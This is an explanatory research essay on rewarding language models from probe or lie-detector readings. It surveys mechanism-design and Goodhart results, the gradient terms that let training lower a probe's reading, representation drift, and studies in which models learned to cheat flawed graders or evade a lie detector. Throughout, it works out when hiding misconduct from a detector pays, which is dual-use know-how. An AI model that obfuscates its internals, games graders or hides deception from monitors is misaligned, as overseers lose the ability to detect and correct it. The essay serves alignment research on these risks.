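The designer has to keep her promises even after she learns an AI's capability. In the example where bias rises with capability, she offers every AI a cap of about 0.749. If an AI of capability 1 reveals its capability, she learns that its bias is 0.3 and would prefer to lower its cap to 0.7. An AI that expected this would fail the test on purpose. Developers publish policies that link test results to restrictions, but they can revise those policies.

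The theory also assumes that agents know their own types and have settled preferences, to which the designer adds rewards. This fits a finished model better than one in training, where rewards change its preferences. Bergemann and colleagues' model also has only one round of reporting and action. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends it to agents whose types change over time, so that the prospect of future permissions can encourage good behaviour now. Tian also separates verification, which limits what an agent can claim, from monitoring, which produces evidence about what it is or does.

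The most important assumption is that agents can't forge evidence. This assumption is most plausible for capabilities, though even there a model that has memorised leaked answers can pass a test of a skill it lacks. If agents could fake any score, they would all fake the one that gets the loosest cap, and testing would be no better than a common cap, even where bias falls with capability.

The assumption is harder to defend for bias, since a biased agent can behave well during testing. Bergemann and colleagues' model of bias therefore lets any agent claim any bias, which makes it valuable to read the bias directly. But the reading helps only if the agent can't change the reading while keeping its bias. In the example with biases of 0 and 0.5, if the biased agent always appears unbiased and the designer believes the reading, she gives both agents a cap of 1. Her average loss is then 0.083,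 the same as if she had never used the AI.

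## What does an agent gain by altering what is measured?

Whether an agent gains by altering a reading of its internals depends on what it gives up to do so, how far the alteration lowers the chance of detection, and how severe the penalty is.

### The break-even point

Suppose an agent gets $H$ for behaving honestly. If it misbehaves, it gets $G$ when nobody notices and $-L$ when a detector catches it, which happens with probability $d$. Misconduct is then worth, on average,

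$$(1-d)G - dL = G - d(G+L).$$

This is more than $H$ only if

$$d < \frac{G-H}{G+L}.$$

With $G = 2$, $H = 1$ and $L = 1$, the threshold detection rate is 1/3. A detector that catches half of all misconduct is enough to keep a calculating agent honest, because misbehaving would yield 0.5 on average and honesty yields 1.

Now suppose the agent can alter the reading so that the detector catches misconduct only one time in ten. Misconduct then yields an expected payoff of 1.7 before accounting for any effect of the alteration itself, so it beats honesty if the alteration reduces the payoff by less than 0.7. For a neural network in training, this reduction might come from worse performance on the task or a larger KL penalty. If the developer raises $L$ to 5, hidden misconduct yields only 1.3, and the reduction has to be less than 0.3. At $L = 8$, hidden misconduct yields no more than honesty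 even if the alteration doesn't reduce the payoff at all.

An agent that will misbehave anyway ignores $H$, so lowering $d$ by $x$ is worth $x(G+L)$ to it. Cutting $d$ from 0.5 to 0.1 is worth 1.2 when $L$ is 1 and 2.8 when $L$ is 5. The higher penalty deters an agent that weighs its options, but it also more than doubles what an agent that will misbehave regardless gains by hiding.

If the wrongdoer can choose how much to hide, a higher penalty can reduce the number caught. Suppose lowering $d$ by $x$ reduces the wrongdoer's payoff by $10x^2$. The best choice is then $x = (G+L)/20$, which takes $d$ from 0.5 to 0.35 when $L$ is 1, and to 0.15 when $L$ is 5. Raising the penalty never increases the payoff from misconduct in this model, but here the detector catches fewer than half as many committed wrongdoers at the higher penalty as at the lower one. That matters to a developer who also uses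 the detector to identify dangerous models.

### How large should the penalty be?

Economists have studied the same problem in law enforcement. *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections* recounts Gary Becker's 1968 argument that fines should be as high as possible when detection is expensive, because an authority can then inspect less without reducing compliance. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, showed that the highest fine may not be best if offenders can pay to reduce their chance of being caught. Langlais extended Malik's model and found conditions under which the highest fine is still best for society, although harsher policies lead to fewer arrests and possibly more crime.

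Results on probabilistic verification are more encouraging. Caragiannis, Elkind and colleagues (2012), in *Mechanism Design*, proved that if every lie has some chance of detection, however small, a designer can implement any rule by offering payments large enough that agents won't risk losing them by lying. Ferraioli and Ventre (2018), in *Probabilistic Verification for Obviously Strategyproof Mechanisms*, found a similar trade-off between the chance of detection and the size of fines, but they doubt that a designer could always enforce the fines required.

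These results treat the chance of detection as fixed. If an agent can reduce it to zero by giving up $c$ of its payoff, misconduct yields $G - c$ whatever the penalty is, so no penalty deters the agent when $c$ is below $G - H$.

The results also assume that honest agents are never punished. Suppose instead that the detector wrongly flags an honest agent one time in ten, and that a wrongdoer can make its reading look just like an honest agent's. The expected payoff is then $0.9H - 0.1L$ for honesty, and $0.9G - 0.1L$ for hidden misconduct before subtracting the payoff lost in altering the reading. The penalty term is the same in both, so with $G = 2$ and $H = 1$ misconduct yields 0.9 more at every value of $L$. Honest agents also have a reason to alter their readings, since avoiding false alarms would raise their expected payoff by $0.1(H+L)$, which is 0.2 when $L$ is 1 and 0.6 when $L$ is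 5.

A detector that catches only large lies may be of little use. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, nearly every voting rule with three or more possible winners sometimes rewards a voter for lying about their preferences. Caragiannis and colleagues proved that this holds even if voters can get away with nothing more than swapping two neighbouring candidates in their ranking.

### Tests that agents can falsify

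A designer who expects falsification can allow for it when setting the test. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, give the example of defeat devices, which reduce a car's emissions only while someone is testing it. In their model, a regulator wants to approve every car whose quality $s$ is at least 0. Approval is worth 1 to the manufacturer, which can make a car of quality $s$ look like one of quality $t$. In one of their examples this costs

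$$k \, \frac{t-s}{1+t-s}, \quad t \geq s,$$

and quality is spread evenly between −3 and 2.

If $k = 2$, the regulator can get exactly the result she wants by setting the pass mark at 1. Making a car of quality 0 look like a 1 costs as much as approval is worth, so manufacturers falsify results only for cars between 0 and 1, which then pass, as the regulator intended. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this productive falsification and prove that an optimal test has to induce it.

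The manufacturers of good cars bear the cost. The lowest $k$ at which the regulator can get everything she wants is 1.5. The pass mark is then 2, the top of the scale, and these manufacturers falsify their results at a cost of about two-thirds of what approval of their cars is worth. A developer who copied this method would make the threshold on a deception probe stricter than good conduct requires, so well-behaved models would have to alter their readings to meet it.

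When falsification is cheaper, the regulator has to accept mistakes. At $k = 1.3$, she approves a car just below the standard about 13% of the time, so that its manufacturer has no reason to falsify. At $k = 1$, she also rejects 20% of good cars. If falsification is free, she learns nothing from the test.

The buyer can do better if she can detect falsification itself. Suppose a supplier submits many products, of which 30% are good. The buyer gains 1 by approving a good product and loses 1 by approving a bad one, and the supplier can falsify for free. The buyer can see how often the supplier falsifies, but not which products are affected. With a pass–fail test, the supplier falsifies until half the products that pass are bad, and the buyer gains nothing.

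A test with three grades changes this. In one such test, good products get a clear pass two-thirds of the time and a borderline grade otherwise, while bad products get a borderline grade one time in seven and otherwise fail. If the supplier is honest, the borderline group is half good and half bad, so the buyer is just willing to approve it. Any falsification makes most of the group bad, so she rejects all of it. An honest supplier gets 40% of its products approved and can't get more by falsifying. The buyer gains 0.2 per product, out of a possible 0.3.

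Perez-Richet and Skreta proved that when there are only two levels of quality, the best test of this kind gives the buyer at least half of what she would gain with full information, even if falsification is free. If she could commit to rejecting everything from a supplier that falsifies, she would get the full gain. A developer therefore benefits from detecting tampering with a reading, as well as the misconduct it conceals.

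Testing more intensively can also backfire. In *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026), an employer keeps a worker on probation and chooses a test at every moment. A bad worker sees the test and can pay to fake the evidence. To deter this, the employer has to limit how intensively she tests. If she can't commit to future tests, she mostly uses tests that can produce only a pass, which leads to hiring, or tests that can produce only a failure, which leads to firing. If she can commit, she keeps the same test throughout, even when she is almost certain whether the worker is good or bad.

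### How much weight should a reading get?

Many decisions are matters of degree, such as how much reward to attach to a probe's reading. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study a designer who wants to match her decision to an agent's true quality $V$, but sees only a measure $M$ that the agent can inflate. If she sets her decision equal to $\beta M$, the measure becomes

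$$M = V + \beta g,$$

where $g$ is the agent's gaming ability. The more weight $\beta$ she gives the measure, the more agents inflate it.

Suppose $V$ and $g$ are independent, with averages of 0 and variances of 1. The designer's expected squared error is then $(1-\beta)^2 + \beta^4$.

| How the designer chooses the weight | Weight $\beta$ | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the measure | 0 | 1.000 |
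| Trusts it as if nobody will respond | 1 | 1.000 |
| Refits it to new data until it stops changing | 0.68 | 0.318 |
| Commits to the best weight in advance | 0.59 | 0.289 |

In this example, trusting the measure fully is as bad as ignoring it. Refitting removes most of the loss, but the designer does even better by committing to give the measure less weight than the data seem to justify. Lowering the weight a little from 0.68 makes her decision fit the data only slightly worse, and it reduces the gaming that makes the data unreliable. The commitment is hard to keep because, at a weight of 0.59, the resulting data would support a weight of 0.74.

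Information is lost here because agents differ in gaming ability. If every agent had the same $g$, the designer could subtract $\beta g$ and recover $V$ exactly. A developer makes the mistake in the table's second row by measuring a probe's accuracy on models that have never trained against it and using that accuracy to set the probe's weight in the reward.

### Improvement or gaming?

Agents can also raise a measure by improving what it is meant to track. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) asked when a scoring rule leads agents to do this. In their main example, a student can study, cheat on the test, or copy the homework. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points each to the test and homework scores, an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test score alone, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework score alone.

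A student has ten hours to raise two scores, a test score that can be gamed by cheating and a second score that can be gamed by copying. If the teacher grades only the test, the student gets 30 points by cheating and 20 by studying. Gaming also earns more than studying if she grades only the second score. If she adds the two scores, studying gives 40 points because it raises both, while any mixture of cheating and copying gives 30.

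This works only if gaming is not too efficient. To replace an hour of studying without lowering either score, the student needs 2/3 of an hour of cheating and 2/3 of an hour of copying, which is more than an hour in total. If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, 0.4 hours of each would be enough, leaving time to raise the scores further. No grading scheme that rewards higher scores could then get the student to study. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that whenever some scheme of this kind can induce the desired effort, a weighted sum of the scores can too.

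A developer could similarly combine several probes with tests of behaviour, since real honesty should improve every result. This helps only if fooling each probe or test takes separate effort. If the student found one trick that raised both scores by 2.5 points an hour, 0.8 hours of it would replace an hour of studying, and grading both would no longer help.

Agents that are almost good enough may be the most tempted to game the measure. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models a choice between reliable improvement and manipulation, which takes less effort but may fail. In every equilibrium, agents close to the pass mark choose manipulation. Moving the pass mark changes which agents manipulate, but the overall pattern depends on how the two options compare in effort and effectiveness.

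### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised a shorter version, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. To make this testable, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as

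$$M = V + \xi,$$

where $V$ is the true goal and $\xi$ is the error. In Frankel and Kartik's model, the error is $\beta g$.

The test is to score many agents on $M$ and $V$ separately, keep the fraction $\alpha$ with the highest $M$, and see how $V$ changes among them as $\alpha$ shrinks. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) distinguish four outcomes in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*.

| Outcome | As selection on $M$ gets stricter |
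|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Average $V$ rises to its maximum, and $M$ still predicts $V$ among the agents kept |
| Benign | Average $V$ rises to its maximum, but the correlation between $M$ and $V$ falls to zero |
| Weak | Average $V$ stays below its maximum |
| Strong | Average $V$ falls to its minimum |

The outcome depends largely on how common extreme errors are. If $V$ and $\xi$ are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 1 and 0.25, raising an already high cut-off by 1 raises average $V$ by about 0.8. If $V$ has an upper limit and the errors follow an exponential distribution, average $V$ eventually stops rising. If very large errors are more common than very large values of $V$, an extreme score usually comes from a large error, and stricter selection can do harm.

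El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that when large errors are common, keeping less than a fraction $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$ of the candidates can be counterproductive, where $\rho$ is the correlation between $M$ and $V$ before selection. At a correlation of 0.9, that minimum would be about half the candidates, and keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

Errors may also depend on $V$. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which large errors are more likely when $V$ is low, and average $V$ falls to its minimum as selection tightens. Obfuscation could easily follow this pattern, because the agents that misbehave have the most to gain from a false reading.

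Training usually increases the pressure on a measure gradually. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calculates how far the true reward has fallen from its peak by the end of optimisation. Measuring this drop for a probe requires evidence of $V$ that training hasn't affected, such as a direct investigation of the model's conduct or a detector that developers kept out of training.

### Planning and selection

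An agent can obfuscate deliberately only if it knows or suspects that a detector exists, predicts how an alteration would change the reading, and judges that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, which it credits to David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, and deliberate obfuscation falls under the "adversarial" one. Others need no adversary. In the "regressional" mechanism, the measure is imperfectly correlated with the goal, so selecting for high scores also selects for errors. In the "extremal" mechanism, strong optimisation leads to cases where the correlation no longer holds.

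Suppose a developer has 1,000 variants of a model, of which 900 are honest and 100 misbehave. A detector catches 90 of the 100, and the developer discards them. The share of variants that misbehave falls from 10% to about 1%, but the detector can't find any of the ten that remain.

If the developer then copies each variant in proportion to its reward, with 1 for honesty and 2 for undetected misconduct, the ratio of undetected wrongdoers to honest variants doubles every round, even if none of the wrongdoers know about the detector. After seven rounds there are 1,280 undetected wrongdoers for every 900 honest variants, or 59% of the total.

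Planning and selection can lead to the same behaviour because both favour whatever has the higher payoff. Hidden misconduct is worth $G - d(G+L) - c$, where $d$ is the remaining chance of detection and $c$ is the payoff lost in making the alteration. A planner compares this with $H$ before acting, while under selection the variants that earn more become more common. The break-even condition can therefore apply to systems that do no calculation, as can the theory of Bergemann and colleagues.

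Evasion by planning and evasion by selection call for different precautions. Keeping a detector secret may hinder a planner, though Kleinberg and Raghavan warn that people can often work out a secret rule by observing its decisions. Secrecy does nothing against selection, which depends only on how the detector affects the reward. Selecting less strongly, or for fewer rounds, gives variants that escape detection less chance to spread, but a capable planner might obfuscate from the start. Selection also can't favor such a variant until one arises, whereas a planner can set out to create one.

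Searching a model's reasoning for an intention to deceive might expose a model that plans to deceive, but it would miss obfuscation that arose through selection rather than planning. Experiments that train models against lie detectors therefore have to measure the models' behavior separately, whether or not the models show signs of planning.

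## How does a reward read from weights or activations change a network?

Selection can favour a variant only once it exists, and in a neural network the training updates determine which variants arise. A developer who rewards a good reading from the weights or activations wants updates that change what the model does, but the same reward can produce updates that change only the reading. The mix of these two kinds of update depends on how the training program turns the reading into weight changes.

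### Penalties on weights

Developers have long trained networks on losses that depend on their weights. (Training lowers a loss, so a penalty adds to the loss, just as it subtracts from a reward.) Weight decay adds a multiple of the sum of the squared weights to the ordinary loss $L(\theta)$, while a common sparsity penalty adds a multiple of the sum of their absolute values:

$$L(\theta) + \lambda \sum_i \theta_i^2 \qquad\text{or}\qquad L(\theta) + \lambda \sum_i |\theta_i|.$$

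Weight decay pulls each weight towards zero in proportion to its size, so it pulls thirty times as hard on a weight of 3 as on a weight of 0.1. The sparsity penalty pulls equally hard on both, which takes many small weights all the way to zero.

If a tiny network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, weights of 4 and 1 give the same output as weights of 2 and 2, because both pairs multiply the input by 4. But the squared weights add up to 17 for the first pair and 8 for the second, and the absolute values add up to 5 and 4. Training with a small penalty on either sum therefore moves the weights from 4 and 1 towards 2 and 2, and the network's output hardly changes.

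Weight decay usually shrinks weights only slightly at each step. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, used settings that shrink each trained weight by at most seven millionths of its value per step. Researchers also apply sparsity penalties to activations, most often in a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many features, with only a few active at once. People can often name these features, which makes them useful for training.

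A penalty on weights has to go into the loss rather than the reward, because it is the same for every sample and would cancel out of the reward. In the loss, it affects the weights only because the training program computes its derivative.

### Two ways to raise the reward

A reward read from activations depends on the weights in two ways. Let $\pi_\theta(y)$ be the probability that the model writes output $y$ in reply to some prompt, and let $h_\theta(y)$ be the activations it computes in doing so. The expected reward is

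$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, R\big(y, h_\theta(y)\big).$$

Both the probability and the activations change with $\theta$, so the product rule gives two terms. Since $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, they are

$$\nabla_\theta J = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big]}_{\text{text term}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{\partial R}{\partial h}\, \nabla_\theta h_\theta(y)\Big]}_{\text{activation term}}.$$

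The gradient of the expected reward has two terms. The text term makes well-rewarded outputs more likely. It needs only the reward's value, so it works even for a pass–fail test. The activation term changes the activations behind each output so that the same output gets a higher reward. It needs the reward's derivative, which is easy to compute for a probe. In *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015) proved a general version of this formula for any computation that mixes random sampling with differentiable steps.

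Suppose a model gives a deceptive answer half the time and an honest one otherwise. A probe for deception reads 0.9 on the deceptive answer and 0.1 on the honest one, and the reward is 1 minus the reading. The deceptive answer therefore gets a reward of 0.1 and the honest one gets 0.9, for an average of 0.5.

If training makes the model deceive 40% of the time instead of 50%, the average reward rises to 0.58. If training doesn't change the answers but lowers the reading on the deceptive answer from 0.9 to 0.8, the average rises to 0.55. If the first change continues until the model is always honest, the average reaches 0.9. It also reaches 0.9 if the second change continues until the deceptive answer reads 0.1, although the model still deceives half the time.

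Each change weakens the incentive for the other. Once the model deceives only one time in ten, lowering the reading by 0.1 adds just 0.01 to the average reward. If the reading falls early, the two answers earn nearly the same, so little pressure towards honesty remains. The outcome depends on how easily the weights can produce each change, which the formula doesn't determine.

### Three designs

Differentiating through the probe keeps the activation term, and the text term is also present if the model samples its own outputs. In supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to predict existing text, the outputs are fixed, so the probe contributes only the activation term. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, this way on toxic internet comments, adding a toxicity probe's reading to the usual loss. Training could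 lower that part of the loss only by changing the activations, so any improvement in the model's writing had to result from those changes.

A standard policy gradient drops the activation term. In the example, suppose training samples two deceptive answers and two honest ones. The average reward is 0.5, so each honest answer gets $\Psi = 0.4$ and each deceptive one gets $\Psi = -0.4$. The update treats these as fixed numbers attached to text, and collecting more samples would not restore the missing term. The same omission pushes a policy gradient learner towards two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, where the reward also depends on the policy itself. Although the update ignores the reward's dependence on the model's internals, the reward still changes if the reading changes for some other reason.

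When the reward is read from a frozen copy, the activation term is zero because the copy's activations don't depend on $\theta$. Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, used this design to train a model to write practice problems of the right difficulty for another model. They point out that freezing the copy makes the reward a function of the generated problem. Wehner and Fritz's other method works the same way. Before training, the original model wrote five replies to each prompt, and the probe picked the least and most toxic. Training then made the model prefer the less toxic of the two.

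The table shows how the designs differ in the example, including what happens if the trained model's reading on the deceptive answer falls from 0.9 to 0.1.

| Design | Update favours the honest answer | Update directly lowers the reading | Reward for deceiving after the reading falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differentiate through the probe | Yes | Yes | 0.9 |
| Policy gradient, model's own activations | Yes | No | 0.9 |
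| Policy gradient, frozen copy | Yes | No | 0.1 |

The frozen copy is the safest of the three against a change in the model's internals, but only because the reward no longer depends on them. Training can still favour text that the probe misjudges. Wolf and colleagues found that training against one fixed probe narrowed their model's output towards a single topic. Using the lowest score from several probes as the reward reduced the narrowing and kept most of the gain in useful problems.

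It is less clear how the other two designs compare. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda is less worried about rewards that don't pass gradients through the probe. A commenter on the post disagrees, expecting differentiation through a probe to mostly defeat that one probe, and reinforcement learning to produce changes that defeat others too. The two-term gradient can't settle this because it describes an update's intended effect, not its side effects.

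### Why activations drift anyway

To measure how far a model's internals have moved, researchers can run the trained model and the original on the same text and compare the probe's readings. Wong and colleagues define representation drift as the difference,

$$p\big(h_\theta(y)\big) - p\big(h_0(y)\big),$$

where $h_0$ stands for the original model's activations. If the probe reads 0.9 on the original model and 0.6 on the trained one, the drift is −0.3. Since the text is the same, a change in what the model writes can't account for it.

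The reading $p$ can drift even when the reward has no activation term, because a network uses the same weights for many purposes. An update that makes the honest answer more likely also changes weights that help compute the activations behind the deceptive one. For a small step of size $\eta$ in direction $g$, the reading changes by about $\eta\, \nabla_\theta p \cdot g$. This is zero only if $g$ is perpendicular to $\nabla_\theta p$, and nothing in ordinary training keeps them perpendicular. Using a frozen copy prevents the drift from affecting the reward, but doesn't stop the drift itself.

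Training can change a model's activations even when the reward doesn't depend on a probe. Wehner and Fritz repeated their preference training with replies chosen by a toxicity classifier that read only the text. They then trained new probes on each model and measured their AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random toxic reply above a random harmless one. The AUC was 0.77 for the model trained with the text classifier and 0.93 for the one trained with a single probe. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training on the probe's choices favored keeping the features that the probe uses. Each result comes from one noisy run, so the ordering may not replicate.

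Drift can also be slight. Prasad and colleagues trained a model to fix its false claims, using a reward from probes that read a frozen copy of the model. They later used the same probes to choose among the trained model's corrections. The chosen corrections succeeded about as often whether the probes read the frozen copy's activations or the trained model's, so training hadn't noticeably made the probes less reliable.

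When the probe reads the model being trained, drift in its readings can change which answer training favours. Suppose the task reward is 1 for the deceptive answer and 0.5 for the honest one. Subtracting the probe's readings of 0.9 and 0.1 leaves rewards of 0.1 and 0.4, so training favours honesty. If the deceptive answer's reading drifts down to 0.5, its reward rises to 0.5 and training begins to favour deception, even if the reading fell only as a side effect of training.

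Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on programming problems with a flawed grader and penalised it when a probe detected cheating. The model learned to cheat in most runs, and the probe's readings fell by an average of 0.24 relative to those for the original model. They note that this result contradicts earlier work, which had not found that ordinary reward penalties were enough to cause such a change.

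A probe trained on examples of cheating in the same environment suppressed the cheating, but its readings still fell by 0.32 in new runs. Drift in the readings therefore doesn't prove misconduct, though it does make the probe less trustworthy. When the researchers dropped flagged answers from training instead of penalising them, the readings did not drift, although some models still learned to cheat. The lack of drift may be because a dropped answer produces no update, while a penalised one pushes the weights away from whatever produced it.

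### Editing activations during training

Instead of paying for a reading, a developer can alter the activations directly while the model trains. Suppose a concept corresponds to a direction $v$ in the space of activations, scaled to length 1. The developer can delete the concept or add more of it:

$$\text{ablation: } h \to h - (h \cdot v)\,v \qquad\qquad \text{steering: } h \to h + \alpha v.$$

Most of this work is meant to prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task, such as giving bad financial advice, starts to misbehave in unrelated conversations.

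Concept ablation fine-tuning deletes an unwanted concept from a model's activations throughout training. As *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) explains, researchers first fine-tune the model normally and record how its activations change. They break the change into components, inspect them and choose those that seem to represent the unwanted concept. They then fine-tune the original model with those components deleted, and stop deleting them when they deploy it. The later layers can't use the concept during training, so they have to fit the data in some other way.

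*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that concept ablation reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in the two models the method's inventors tested. The method requires access to the weights and someone to interpret the features of each new model. The paper also notes that nobody had tested the method on the wider range of models used in the paper's own experiments.

Preventative steering adds the direction for an unwanted trait to the model's activations during training. Suppose fitting the training text requires a strength of 5 along that direction, and the model currently produces 2. Ordinary fine-tuning would change the weights until the model produced 5. If the training program adds 3, the weights can stay as they are, and the strength returns to 2 when the developer removes the addition at deployment. The direction is usually a persona vector. As Lambert describes, researchers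 compute it by subtracting the average activations for replies without the trait from those for replies with it.

Steering can also help a model learn a behaviour. *VSPO* (2026) steers a model while it generates samples for reinforcement learning, so that the samples vary more in the behaviour of interest and training has more to select from. The aim is a lasting change in the weights, which preventative steering tries to avoid.

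*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found that deleting a small set of directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment, but deleting the same directions from the weight updates had no effect. A likely explanation is that other weight changes can build on the directions if they are still present in the activations. The result may not be specific to misalignment, because the deleted directions overlapped substantially with the direction for the model's ordinary assistant behaviour.

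*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) shows that as a penalty on activations along $v$ grows without limit, it forces $h \cdot v$ to zero, just as ablation does. A third option is to penalise the later layers for responding to $v$, so the concept can stay in the activations without affecting the output. If the later layers are linear, all three methods produce the same training dynamics. With all three, the network can still learn to represent the concept elsewhere.

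Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tested a penalty of this kind in *BLOCK-EM*. They looked for sparse autoencoder features that could cause misalignment when added to a normal model and reduce it when subtracted from a misaligned one. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give bad financial advice while penalising shifts in 20 of these features in the misaligned direction. For a feature that increases with misalignment, the penalty is the square of any increase over its value in a frozen copy of the model, so a rise from 2 to 5 adds 9 to the loss and a fall adds nothing.

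Without the penalty, the model gave misaligned answers to 40% of unrelated test prompts. A very strong penalty reduced this to 2.8% but made 12% of answers incoherent. When the researchers also froze the layers after the penalised one, misalignment fell to about 3% with almost no loss of coherence. At similar performance on the narrow task, the method reduced misalignment more than preventative steering or a KL penalty did.

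These updates came entirely from an activation term, yet they changed the model's behaviour. The change seems to have depended on which features were penalised, since penalising random features had little effect. Rewarding or penalising activations is more promising when researchers have shown that the activations cause the behaviour, which a probe's accuracy alone doesn't establish.

### Retraining the probe

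If activations drift, a probe trained on the original model gradually goes out of date. The developer could retrain it during the run on examples from the current model. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* calls the changing meaning of a model's components one of the hardest problems in using interpretability to guide training. There is some evidence that a closely matched probe helps. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on the results of particular runs, then repeated those runs with the probe in place and found no drift and no cheating.

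Nanda accepts that regular retraining would probably make a probe more effective, but considers it more dangerous than keeping the probe fixed. A model trained against a fixed probe may come to represent deception differently, but the developer can probably train a new probe afterwards to find the new representation. If the developer retrains the probe every 100 steps, training pushes the model away from each new representation that a probe can read, and so selects against any readable representation of deception.

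An older technique, iterative nullspace projection, shows where this can lead. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) describes how it trains a linear classifier to detect a concept, deletes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats until no linear classifier can find the concept. This is useful for removing a concept from data, but it would be a serious problem for a developer who needs to detect deception, particularly if the model could still deceive.

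A commenter on Nanda's post objects that this gives no reason to stop after the first probe. Training against a probe might improve the model, move the concept to where a new probe can find it, or hide it from probes altogether. If the concept has moved but is still readable, the commenter argues, training against a new probe carries much the same risk as before, so anyone who accepted the first risk should accept the second. Nanda replies that taking the risk repeatedly will eventually make probes stop working.

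Both could be right. If each round had a 5% chance of making the concept unreadable, the chance that it had become unreadable by the end of 20 rounds would be 64%. Nobody knows the real chance per round, and it may well vary.

Wehner and Fritz's results support only the use of new probes after training. When they differentiated through a probe, the AUC of the probes used in training fell slightly, to between 0.94 and 0.96, while newly trained probes had an AUC between 0.96 and 0.97. They didn't train against the new probes, so their experiment provides little evidence about repeated retraining.

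Training against a probe is less dangerous when the probe reads a frozen copy of the model, because the copy's activations can't change to evade it. Wolf and colleagues explored retraining the probe in this setup. They took problems that the probe had rated highly but that turned out to be useless, and added them as negative examples for training the next probe. This corrects the probe's mistakes about text without rewarding the trained model for becoming harder to read. But it requires another way to find out which outputs were bad, which the developer often lacked to begin with.

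### Giving training an easier path

Nanda argues that an intervention can sometimes work even if it is possible to defeat, because training tends to find the solution that is easiest to reach. If the model can do well on the task in an acceptable way, the intervention only has to make the unwanted solution harder to reach than the acceptable one.

Suppose training would find an unwanted solution in 100 steps and an acceptable one in 120. An intervention that delays the unwanted solution by 30 steps is enough to make training find the acceptable one first, even if a determined effort could defeat the intervention. Nanda, who helped develop concept ablation fine-tuning, thinks it works for roughly this reason. A model can learn to give bad financial advice without becoming malicious in general, so deleting the general concept still leaves it a way to fit the data. Prasad and colleagues similarly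 suggest that their model learned to correct its claims because this was easier than fooling the probe.

The argument fails when the model can't find an acceptable solution. If it can't solve a programming problem honestly, cheating is the only way to earn the reward, and no finite delay will be enough. Wong and colleagues' experiments fit this. The model learned to cheat in every run on hard problems without monitoring, compared with 60% of unmonitored runs on a set that included easier ones.

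Penalising features can also fail if training goes on too long, because the easiest solution to find may not be the one that scores best in the end. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu continued training beyond a single pass through the data, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. They found additional features in the resulting model and repeated the experiment with those penalised too, which kept misalignment lower. However, they had to let the method fail once to find these features.

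Goodfire follows a similar principle of not fighting gradient descent. In its example, a developer wants a model to learn arithmetic from text written in a pirate's voice, but the model learns the voice too. According to Goodfire, deleting the pirate direction from each update fails because training still rewards talking like a pirate, so the model learns another way to do it. A better method would control what the model learns from the data while removing that pressure. Preventative steering, one of Goodfire's inspirations, fits this principle because if the training program supplies the pirate voice, there is less pressure to change the weights to produce it.

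To follow this principle, a developer has to identify the unwanted lesson before the model learns it. That is easy for a pirate accent, but much harder for a form of deception that nobody has described or whose features the available tools can't detect. The principle also gives little help when the reward is wrong. If a flawed test rewards cheating, steering might supply the tendency to cheat during training and keep it out of the weights, but the model would still have no reason to learn to solve the problem, so the developer would have to fix the test.

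## Do rewards read from activations improve conduct in practice?

Several research teams have trained language models on rewards or labels from a probe. Some models became more honest or stopped cheating, while others learned to score well on the probe without behaving any better. The probe's accuracy before training explains part of this difference, but less than the size of the reward for an honest answer and how easily the model could find one.

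### A lie detector that helps to label answers

Checking whether an answer is true is expensive, and people who don't check may prefer a convincing lie. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied a cheaper approach. The developer has a small share of the answers carefully checked, trains a lie detector on the results, and then has careful labellers review only the answers the detector flags.

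Cundy and Gleave's dataset has about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident and the deceptive one denies it. The prompt always contains the relevant facts, so the model can answer honestly without outside knowledge.

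The detector was a linear probe on the middle layer of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Cundy and Gleave trained it on 5% of the data, and a simulated labeller labelled the other 95%. The labeller scored an undetected lie at 2, the truth at 1 and a detected lie at −1, then chose between the truth and the lie with probabilities that depended on these scores. It chose an undetected lie over the truth about 73% of the time.

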